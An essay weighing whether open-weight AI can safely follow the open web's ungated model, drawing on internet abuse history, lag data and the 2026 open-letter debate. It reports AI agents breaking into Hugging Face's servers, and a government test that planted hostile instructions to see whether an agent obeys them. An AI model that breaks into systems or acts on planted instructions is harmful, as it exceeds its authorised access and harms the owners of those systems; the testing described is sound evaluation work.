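# Can advanced AI be deployed without gatekeepers, as the open web was?

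## What counts as open and ungated, on the web and in AI

The internet grew up without a central authority that decided who could connect to it, publish on it or build things for it. People call the result the open web, though its openness was more limited than the name suggests. It has survived decades of fraud, spam and viruses. Developers of advanced AI now face a seemingly similar choice. They can keep a model on their own machines and offer it as a service, or they can publish it for anyone to download. Many people conclude from the web's record that AI can be open too. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the organisation behind the Firefox browser, recalls how an open community stopped one company from controlling how people reached the web, and writes that "the same play is running again, one layer up". Whether he is right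 depends partly on what the web's openness consisted of.

### How the internet came to be open

Some of the web's openness came from engineering decisions about the network beneath it. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) named a rule of thumb that network designers had followed for years without spelling it out. Their main example is moving a file undamaged from computer A to computer B. The disk may misread the file, a program may garble it while copying, the network may lose a piece, or one of the computers may crash halfway. Making the network perfectly reliable would remove only one of these dangers, so the program at B would still have to compute a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents), compare it with the original's, and ask for the file again if the two differ. That check also catches the network's mistakes, so the extra work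 inside the network only reduces how often the file has to be sent again.

They had seen the opposite assumption fail at MIT, where programmers trusted a network that checked each packet of data on every hop between gateways. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. This corrupted the source files of an operating system, and the owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

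The network should carry data, and the computers at the ends should decide what the data is for and check whether it arrived correctly. Saltzer and colleagues allow exceptions for speed. A network that drops one message in a hundred would make long files very slow to send, so it is worth having the network repair some of those losses itself.

Freedom was a by-product of this design, not part of the argument for it. A network that only moves packets doesn't have to be changed when somebody invents a new use for it, so the inventor doesn't need anyone's permission. Tim Berners-Lee built the web on top of the internet in this way, and in 1993 CERN, the physics laboratory where he worked, put the web's software into the public domain. After that, anyone with a connected computer could run a website.

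In their 1984 argument, Saltzer and colleagues also assume that the users at both ends want the file to arrive intact. Where the person at one end is the problem, they accept encrypting all traffic inside the network to guard against "a misbehaving user or application program" that leaks information. Clark returned to the subject in 2000 and, according to Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, recognised that the internet had filled up with spammers and others who did not have their fellow users' interests at heart. The end-to-end principle is a good reason to keep the middle of a network simple, but not to do without checks altogether.

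American law also encouraged openness. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, a website does not count as the publisher of what its users post. If a post libels someone, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but generally not the site that carried it. The protection does not extend to federal crimes or to copyright. A site with millions of users therefore did not have to read every post before it went up, a task that would have made open posting unworkable as a business. The section also protects sites that take material down in good faith, so they remained free to moderate what their users posted.

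### No central gatekeeper, but plenty of gates

Email works this way. Anyone can set up a mail server without a licence, but the receiving server can refuse its messages, and the big providers refuse many. They filter spam and block servers with a bad reputation, and they also close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Although nobody controls all email, almost every message passes through a server whose operator can block it.

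Call any point at which someone can refuse, watch, limit or withdraw access a gate. A central gatekeeper is one body, or a very few, whose permission everyone needs. Email has thousands of gates and no central gatekeeper, and the same goes for the web at large, which added many of its gates in response to abuse. (The system of domain names comes closest to an exception, since a single organisation, ICANN, coordinates it, but ICANN does not vet what people put on their pages.)

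The distinction matters because the web has always had gates. Its record is decent evidence that a technology can manage without a central gatekeeper, but much weaker evidence of how one would fare with no gates at all.

It also complicates the demand that AI should be "like the web". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide who may use their own models, and a customer turned away by one can try another. The market already has no single gatekeeper, although one could fairly argue that so few companies at the top come close to being one together. People who object to this might want many more such companies, or they might want models that nobody can withhold from anyone. The web's history supports the first wish much more than the second.

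### Weights, and who can say no

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, usually many billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight when anyone can download its weights. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host.

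"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though people use it loosely. Open-source software comes with its code and a permissive licence. Most developers of open-weight models publish neither the code nor the data they trained on, and some, such as Meta with its Llama models, also attach restrictive licences. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the open-source definition, asks for. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts the Chinese model Kimi as both open-weight and open source, by the looser test of whether the source code is public. A public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its weights, data and training code, so full openness is possible. But whether a model is gated depends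 on whether its weights are available.

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access. The three most open differ in licence terms and in how much code and data come with the weights. They share a row here because they barely differ in who acts as gatekeeper.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Who can refuse, watch or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | The developer, over its own staff |
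| Hosted application, such as a chatbot | Type requests into the developer's product | The developer |
| API (a channel through which other software sends requests) | Build products on the model | The developer, and for end users also the company that built the product |
| Hosted fine-tuning (extra training on a customer's own examples) | Change how the model behaves | The developer, because the altered copy stays on its service |
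| Weights for download | Run, copy and alter the model anywhere | A hosting company, if the user rents the model from one; nobody, if the user runs a private copy |

The last step toward openness, publishing a model's weights, is the big one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, notes that a developer who has not taken this step can update the safety filters, cut off a customer, monitor use, or shut the model down. Once the weights are published, the developer can do none of these. Zhang concedes that "open" and "closed" are crude labels for a spectrum, but the decision to publish the weights is still binary. A licence may let the developer sue a user who breaks its terms, if the developer finds out, but it does not give the developer a way to shut the model down.

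CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates ungated access in practice. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre, and GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. Because they sent no requests to Z.ai's service, the company could not refuse the test or watch it.

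A model can move between levels over time. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights on the 27th, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until it released them, Moonshot could still decide to withhold them. Theft could also move a closed model into the bottom row, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

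The comparison to email is less accurate in the bottom row. Someone who runs a private mail server still needs other people's servers to accept the mail, but a person running a private model can ask it questions without anyone's cooperation. They meet a gate only when they act on the answer, for example by ordering a chemical or connecting to someone else's computer.

### Two ways to deploy without a gate

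Ungated deployment means putting an AI system into use where no one can refuse or withdraw access, or monitor how the system is used. One way is to publish the weights. The other is to give an AI agent a server, accounts and a task, and then leave it unsupervised. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

Debates about "open AI" often conflate public access to a model with letting it act unsupervised. Publishing a model's weights lets people use it without going through a gatekeeper. Running an agent unsupervised lets the model reach other people's computers with no one checking its actions first, whether or not its weights are public.

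CBS News reports that agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI does not release the weights of its leading models, so by the usual labels this was closed AI. Strictly speaking, the agents were also gated, because OpenAI ran them and could act against them. But gating adds little protection unless someone uses that power in time, and nobody did so before the break-in.

By comparison, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, planted hostile instructions among them, and recorded whether the agent carried them out. The model's weights were open to anyone, but CAISI monitored the agent about as closely as an agent can be monitored.

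The two can also coincide. When an open-weight model runs as an agent on a private server, no developer monitors it and no host can shut it down, so if its owner stops paying attention, nobody is left to stop it.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

This worry is a practical one because the best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed models.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, roughly the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This test is lenient, because the open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out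 ahead in just 5% of the comparisons when Epoch reshuffles the benchmark data. If its score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap on this index had widened slightly.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer numbers on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out and grows until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, so launch-week headlines will understate the usual lag. An open-weight model may still lead on particular tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat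 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

There is some reason to think these figures too kind to open-weight models. Epoch notes that such models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the effect at almost a factor of two. CAISI's results fit this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% against 81% for the closed GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps to itself, the scores were 42% and 78%. (PortBench may simply be the harder test, so prior exposure need not explain the whole difference.)

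CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Its April tests of another Chinese open-weight model had shown a longer lag, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Single skills can also lag more than the general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and about seven for working out from photographs how furniture fits together.

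Open models seem to trail closed ones by three or four months on the public indexes, and perhaps by six to eight on tests that developers have had less chance to prepare for. Epoch and Raschka both add that closed developers may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the gap longer. But even with an eight-month gap, most of the capabilities that a handful of companies control access to today will be available for download within a year if the pattern holds. Many may not need a data centre, since Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

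## How the open web has coped with abuse since 1988

People who say the open web has worked may mean that it grew, that it did more good than harm, that nobody used it to cause a civilisation-scale disaster, or that the losses from its misuse have stayed tolerable. Someone can accept some of these claims and doubt others.

The internet had about 200 host computers (machines that run programs for their users) in 1982 and more than 60,000 by early 1989, according to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 1989). *The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) puts the figure for 2005 at over 353 million. Most people are now online.

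The benefit is harder to measure, because so much of what people get from the web is free. But the internet did have closed rivals. In the 1980s Americans could subscribe to CompuServe, an online service whose owner decided what software ran on it. CompuServe was much safer, because its subscribers' machines exchanged only data with it and never ran programs from it, so a worm couldn't spread. Customers still left for the open network, despite its viruses. Zittrain, a professor of internet law, argues that if the internet had been closed by 1994, many of its main uses would never have developed, because their inventors couldn't have reached an audience. I take this as fairly strong evidence that openness was worth the risks to the people who chose it. It is weaker evidence about people who were harmed without choosing it, such as a company's customers whose records a hacker stole.

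### The Morris worm and the first big repair

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It had several ways in. Sendmail, which handled email on many Unix machines, had a debugging command that let a stranger run programs remotely. Finger, a service for looking up users, didn't limit the length of the text it accepted, and an overlong line overwrote the part of memory that determined what the computer did next. The worm also guessed weak passwords. Once inside an account, it looked for other machines that let that account log in without a password.

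The worm kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too busy running copies of it to do anything else. It did not delete or steal anything.

The common claim that the worm hit 10% of the internet, which Tom's Hardware still repeats, is an extrapolation from MIT's machines. On the Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected about 10% of MIT's 2,000. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, MIT's own account of the incident, calls that rate "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet and got 6,000 machines, which some printed as a minimum. Zittrain gives a range of 1,000 to 6,000. Estimates of the cost range from $96 million to $1.2 billion, and court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* put the clean-up at between $200 and $53,000 per site.

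Most later responses to abuse have followed the same steps as this one. People notice the harm, find its cause, release a fix, and then change a rule or set up an institution so things go better next time. The MIT account is detailed enough to time each step.

The worm started at 5:02 p.m. on Wednesday. Staff at MIT's Media Lab saw strange programs running after 10 p.m., but they assumed the fault was local and stopped the programs. The first warning to a public mailing list came from NASA at 2:28 a.m., more than nine hours after the worm started.

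Finding the cause took longer because there was more than one. At 5:58 a.m., 13 hours after the launch, Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a fix for sendmail and suggested renaming the machine's compiler, since the worm couldn't assemble itself without it. A colleague at Berkeley found the hole in finger at about 8 a.m. and emailed someone about it, who didn't read the email until the crisis was over. People at MIT rediscovered the hole that evening. Bostic posted a repaired version of finger at 10:18 p.m., 29 hours after the launch.

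The fixes were hard to distribute because they had to travel over the network that the worm had clogged. A Harvard programmer anonymously posted correct instructions at 3:34 a.m., but they took more than a day to reach MIT's main system. Some sites had disconnected for safety and couldn't receive anything. The Media Lab announced that it would refuse outside mail until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". Even so, GAO found that most sites had removed the worm after two days.

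A court gave Morris three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050 for releasing the worm. Within weeks of its release, the Defense Department had created CERT, a Computer Emergency Response Team, to collect and pass on warnings. But CERT could not make anyone install a fix. In one break-in soon after the worm, intruders got in through a known hole because the site had not installed a repair the manufacturer had already supplied.

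Nobody could permanently prevent this kind of attack without changing what the internet was. Zittrain illustrates this with an old trick on the American telephone network. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone that AT&T's equipment used to signal an idle line, so callers used it to get free long-distance calls. AT&T stopped this by moving its control signals off the line that carried voices. The internet has no such remedy, because it carries programs and data over the same channel. If its engineers separated the two, people could no longer send one another new software, which is a large part of what the internet is for.

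### Spam and the fast worms

Spam has lasted because, unlike Morris's worm, it makes money for its senders. An extra million emails cost the sender almost nothing, so a handful of buyers can pay for the whole run. By the early 2000s virus writers were also hijacking home computers to send spam, usually without the owners noticing. Zittrain describes an experiment from autumn 2003 in which a researcher connected a PC that posed as a mail server misconfigured to forward anyone's messages. Spammers found it within ten hours. After 66 hours they had tried to send 229,468 different messages through it, to almost 3.4 million addresses.

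Defenders have made spam less profitable and less visible without getting rid of it. It still makes up something like half of all email, but most people see little of it because their email providers filter it out. Hosting companies and network operators have occasionally acted against senders directly. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company that housed the control servers for several of the largest spam networks. The world's spam fell by more than half overnight, and the spammers took months to recover.

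Worms also spread faster in the same years. In January 2003 Slammer infected 90% of the machines running one kind of Microsoft server within fifteen minutes, and in 2004 Sasser infected more than half a million computers in three days. Incidents reported to CERT roughly doubled every year from 1997 to 2003. CERT stopped counting them in 2004 because attacks had become too common for the count to be useful.

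A repair process that took 29 hours in 1988 was too slow for a worm that spread in fifteen minutes, so machines had to be repaired before the attack. In 2004 Microsoft switched on a firewall by default in Windows and pushed users to accept automatic updates, and worms of this kind became rarer. Fixes now depended on Microsoft rather than on millions of people reading a mailing list.

### Mirai, WannaCry and NotPetya

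In 2016, malicious software called Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers that nobody updated. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes its simple method. Mirai had a list of 62 factory-set usernames and passwords, and it tried ten of them, picked at random, on every device it found. This was enough to infect nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

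The operators used these devices as a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that take orders from one place. They had every machine send traffic to a target until ordinary users could no longer reach it. The French host OVH reported attacks of more than a terabit per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

On 21 October 2016 a botnet attacked Dyn, a company that ran part of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became hard to reach, although their own servers were working. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the addresses under attack belonged to name servers for Sony's PlayStation network, and that the same botnet was attacking other gaming companies at about the same time. They conclude that the attacker was probably targeting a games service and disrupted many other sites by accident.

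The commands to attack Dyn mostly came within a single day, but the malware remained in use afterward. Someone had published its source code three weeks before the attack, and rival operators were already building dozens of variants. Later arrests could stop individual operators, but the code was still available to others. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that infections had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. When a variant disrupted Deutsche Telekom's home routers in November 2016, the company quickly fixed them with an update, but many of the other infected devices had no good way to receive one.

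In May 2017, WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It used a hole in Windows that America's National Security Agency had kept secret for its own spying, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tools. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments, and estimates of the attack's cost run from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.

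WannaCry was stopped partly by luck. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw that the malware tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it to track infections. It turned out that WannaCry shut itself down when the address answered.

NotPetya, released six weeks later, had no such switch. Attackers slipped it into an update for a Ukrainian accounting program, so it reached businesses through the same kind of channel that delivers repairs. It displayed a ransom demand, mostly to disguise the destruction of data. Minárik, in *NotPetya (2017)*, puts the ransom collected in the first week at about $10,000 and worldwide losses at more than $10 billion. The radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl went offline. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military, which makes the attack an act of war or something close to it. The security firm ESET placed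 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

Nobody stopped the NotPetya malware in time to protect the shipping company Maersk, which said it had to spend up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers (Fortune, 2018). Maersk recovered the directory that held its network together from a single surviving copy in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to take the machine offline before NotPetya arrived.

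The best thing about the open web's record is that, measured by cost, it has never come near a civilisation-scale disaster. A bad hurricane costs several times as much as NotPetya did. It's less clear how much credit the defences deserve. GAO thought that a few changes would have made the Morris worm widely destructive, and Zittrain said that the worms of 2003 and 2004 could have wiped every disk they reached. He attributed the calm of the 1990s to hackers who disapproved of destruction, better administrators, home users who were only online for short periods, and the fact that there was no money in viruses. Most of these protections had weakened by 2006.

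The criminals who came later had their own reason for restraint, since a thief usually needs the victim's computer and bank account to keep working. Going 38 years without a catastrophe is good evidence that catastrophes are not common on the internet, but it cannot rule out a rare one, especially when several near misses ended because of a lucky guess or a power cut.

### How large the losses are

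Ordinary losses from internet crime are large and growing. Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2025, up 26% in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up 85% of those losses, and the number of complaints passed a million. People over 60 reported about $7.7 billion in losses, up 37%, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

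These are only reported losses, and some of the figures are plainly too low. The FBI recorded $32.3 million in ransomware losses in all of 2025, about a ninth of what Maersk alone lost to NotPetya. Security Point Break (2026) explains that many victims leave out the cost of lost business and repairs when they file a complaint.

The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, tries to correct for under-reporting. It estimates that online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is over seven times the FBI's total. But the group applies a multiplier to the FBI's data, and its estimate rose by almost the same percentage as the FBI's, so it isn't an independent check and is only accurate if the multiplier is right.

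The White House's Council of Economic Advisers earlier estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, or roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP. That estimate included losses that the FBI's complaints mostly miss, such as stolen trade secrets and disrupted businesses, so the two can't be combined to show a trend. The FBI's figure for 2025 is less than 0.1% of GDP, and the Consumer Federation's is about 0.5%.

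An economy can absorb the loss on any of these figures. Whether the loss is tolerable also depends on who bears it, because a loss that is small relative to GDP can still include a retired couple's savings.

The harm from abuse also depends on whether anyone can step in. The FBI's recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers in 2025 and froze $679 million of it, mainly by getting banks to act before the thieves moved the money on. Over half of reported losses now involve cryptocurrency, which people can send to one another without a bank that could freeze the payment. Losses are probably growing partly because fraudsters can now be paid through a system with fewer gatekeepers.

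The harm from images of child abuse can't properly be measured in money. America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a hotline for reporting such images, and most reports come from online platforms. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a total of 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against treating the number of reports as a measure of how much abuse there is. The number of reports is not the number of children abused, and it depends on how hard platforms look and on what the law requires them to report.

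In December 2020 a change in EU law barred platforms from voluntarily scanning for child sexual abuse material, and reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% until lawmakers granted an exemption. There is no reason to think that abuse fell by half. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records that the exemption expired on 3 April 2026, so a fall in European reports this year would not show that abuse had fallen either. A 2024 American law raised the count by requiring platforms to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well. The figures do show that the harm is enormous, and that much of what the authorities know about it comes from companies that can inspect what passes through their services.

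### Who guards the gates

Companies and volunteers added the web's gates one at a time and without an overall plan, usually after some abuse had become too damaging to ignore.

| Gate | Who runs it | What it can refuse | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam blocklists and filters | Mail providers and specialist list-keepers | Mail from servers with a bad record | Send from a fresh or hijacked server |
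| Browser warnings | Browser makers, many of them using Google's list of dangerous sites | Easy access to a suspect page | Move the page to a new address |
| Certificate authorities | Organisations that browser makers trust to confirm who controls a web address | The certificate a site needs for a secure connection | Get a valid certificate for a lookalike address |
| Hosting takedowns | Hosting companies and network operators | Server space or a connection | Find a more tolerant host |
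| Attack filtering | Large networks such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Google | Floods of junk traffic | Send a bigger or better disguised flood |
| App stores | Mainly Apple and Google | An app's place in the store | Install from elsewhere, if the phone allows it |
| Platform moderation | Social networks and other sites that carry users' posts | Posts and accounts | Open a new account or change platform |

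Some abuse gets through every one of these gates. They work because an abuser usually has to get past several of them, and because a gate that stops 95% of attempts can ruin a business that depends on volume, such as spam or mass fraud. The gates do less against an attacker who needs to succeed only once and has time to prepare, as the Russian military did.

The gatekeepers also police one another. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued himself false certificates for Google and other sites. A few browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, without needing a court or regulator to order it, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

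That example also shows how much power some gatekeepers have. Attack filtering may be the clearest case, because it only works at a large scale. In September 2016 the Mirai botnet sent 623 gigabits of traffic per second at the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about cybercrime. This was 35 times larger than the average attack on his site. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, stopped after the attack, and Google took over. Krebs needed nobody's permission to publish, but he needed one of a handful of companies to keep his site online. These companies can also refuse to protect a site they object to. Cloudflare withdrew its protection from the forum 8chan in 2019, after a man posted a manifesto there and then murdered 23 people in El Paso. Most people will think this was the right decision, but a single company made it, and it helped push the site off the web.

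Concentration also makes accidents worse. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. On 18 November 2025 a file used by its bot-detection system doubled in size by mistake and exceeded a limit in the software that passes on customers' traffic. The software crashed across Cloudflare's network, and for around three hours many people could not open X, ChatGPT and a great many smaller sites. Mirai's operators had caused a similar outage by attacking Dyn with a botnet, but this one began with an error in a system meant to keep out abusive traffic.

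The web still has no central gatekeeper, since a site can leave Cloudflare and a reader can change browsers. But so few companies now control some of its gates that it is closer to having one than it was in 1989, when the GAO complained that nobody was in charge.

### Zittrain's forecast of closed devices

Zittrain thought that abuse would lead to gatekeeping on people's own machines. He called the PC and the internet "generative", meaning that strangers could use them to make things the manufacturers had never planned. But a machine that runs any stranger's program will also run a malicious one. As Post, a law professor at Temple University, restated the rest of the argument in a reply, consumers and governments would get tired of the insecurity and demand safer, less open machines, which manufacturers would be happy to sell. Either one spectacular attack or years of small ones might bring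 this about.

Zittrain's examples in 2006 were modest: TiVo, a video recorder that was really a PC but ran only its maker's software, and phones that accepted only programs the network operator had approved. In a 2008 book, written as Apple prepared to let outsiders write iPhone programs under its supervision, he warned of a future of appliances tethered to their makers. A reviewer on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, called his thesis "wildly out of touch with reality" and said that closed gadgets and open networks could coexist.

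Zittrain was mostly right about the devices. Billions of people now do most of their computing on phones whose makers influence or decide which apps can be installed. Almost every app on an ordinary iPhone needed Apple's approval until 2024, when EU law forced Apple to allow rival stores, and Apple still checks the apps those stores sell. Google's Android has always been less restrictive, but in 2025 Google announced plans to block apps from developers who hadn't verified their identity. It later promised to let experienced users bypass the block.

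He was less right about the cause. Apple closed the first iPhone to outside apps in 2007, before malware was much of a problem on phones. Security was a selling point, but so were convenience and design, and control was profitable, since Apple has gone on to earn commissions of up to 30% on sales in its store. No single attack scared people away from open machines, either. Even after Mirai, WannaCry and NotPetya, an ordinary PC will still run a program from an unknown author once it has shown a warning. Windows became safer largely because Microsoft could send out fixes automatically, which didn't require control over what its customers installed.

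The worst part of the forecast, that closed devices would stifle invention by outsiders, has not come true so far. App stores filled up with programs by previously unknown developers, although developers now need Apple's or Google's approval and often pay the companies a share of their revenue. Every phone also comes with a browser, which can open websites published without either company's approval.

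## The argument from the web's record, premise by premise

People who cite the web in favour of open AI rarely spell out the whole argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. The web was open. People could connect, publish and build without a central authority's permission.
2. The harm that came of this stayed bearable.
3. It stayed bearable because of the openness. When something went wrong, plenty of people could find the fault and repair it.
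4. Advanced AI is like the web in the ways that matter.
5. So the harm from open AI will stay bearable too.

Premise 1 is true if "open" means that the web had no central gatekeeper. But the web had many other gatekeepers, so anyone who uses the argument to defend publishing a model's weights has to explain who will fill that role. The best candidates are banks, mail providers and chemical suppliers.

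### The letter of July 2026

The main recent statement of the argument is an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It came out of a political fight in July 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models soon after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, responded on 24 July by sharing the letter in his first ever post on X (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The letter originally had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Microsoft had led the effort, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and by early August 235 companies had signed, including OpenAI.

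The signatories begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who rejected the common view that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the American military relies on it. The signatories think the United States faces "a similar choice" over AI. They expect open weights to make AI cheaper, increase competition, and let customers keep control of their own data.

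They accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they oppose banning open weights, because they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

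This is mostly an argument for premises 3 and 4. The letter contains nothing about worms, botnets or online fraud, and open-source software is a more favorable precedent than the web as a whole.

David Siegel, who co-founded the hedge fund Two Sigma, had drawn the inference more boldly three weeks earlier. In the 1980s he spent two years at MIT arguing with Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, who persuaded him that companies didn't have to keep their code to themselves. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, Siegel (2026) recalls that critics of open source mainly worried about security, but lost the argument because a worldwide community could find and fix problems that secrecy would only have hidden. He writes, "We have run this experiment before. We know how it turns out," and wants governments and philanthropists to fund open AI on the same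 grounds.

Siegel takes the danger objection seriously. He grants that released software provides a capability that a research paper only describes. He replies that published science can also help the wrong people, and "we don't respond by classifying physics". This isn't quite right, since governments do classify the physics of bomb design. He argues more convincingly that we should ask whether open models add meaningful risk to what is already available.

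He also gives a good reason to doubt the comparison with open source. Programmers can read open-source code and change the faulty line, as Keith Bostic did with sendmail in 1988. Users of most open-weight models get what Siegel calls "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain". Outsiders can still learn a lot by testing such a model, and they can retrain it. But nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, so the experience of open-source security applies only partly to open-weight models.

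### What Amodei accepts and what he disputes

Anthropic hadn't signed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July. He agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposes banning legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models. Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be among those businesses, he argues, so a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but stop few attacks.

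He disagrees with the letter's claims about safety. He doesn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and biology is his main example. He wants governments to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed, so that they can judge from evidence how much risk an open model adds. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

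He worries less about openness than about an authoritarian government building stronger models than America's, perhaps in secret. He therefore wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggested. Neither wants a ban, and both accept that a developer can't take weights back after release. They differ over when to act. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is how protections were added to the web. Amodei wants to look for harm before release, because he doubts that people can always repair it afterwards.

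Both sides also have money at stake. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while its big closed-model customers are trying to depend on it less. Replit, a coding platform that signed the letter, doesn't make its own models and would welcome lower prices. OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can sell. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free rivals can take its customers, and limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Amodei says protecting Anthropic's business was never his aim, and his opposition to a ban is some evidence for that. These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make those claims false.

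### What 35 quiet years can show

The web has been open to the public since 1991. Suppose it has caused no catastrophe in those 35 years, meaning no disaster large enough to outweigh the good it has done. How much can we learn from that about the risk?

Assume that every year carries the same chance of a catastrophe, *p*, and that one year has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* safe years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were high, a long quiet run would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would make the run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives the highest rate that survives:

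*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 35 years this comes to about 8% a year, or one catastrophe about every twelve years. The web's record is therefore compatible with a risk that almost everyone would find intolerable.

As a shortcut for the same calculation, doctors divide three by the number of cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

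| Quiet years | Highest yearly rate the record allows | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 99% |
| 35 | 8% | 58% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

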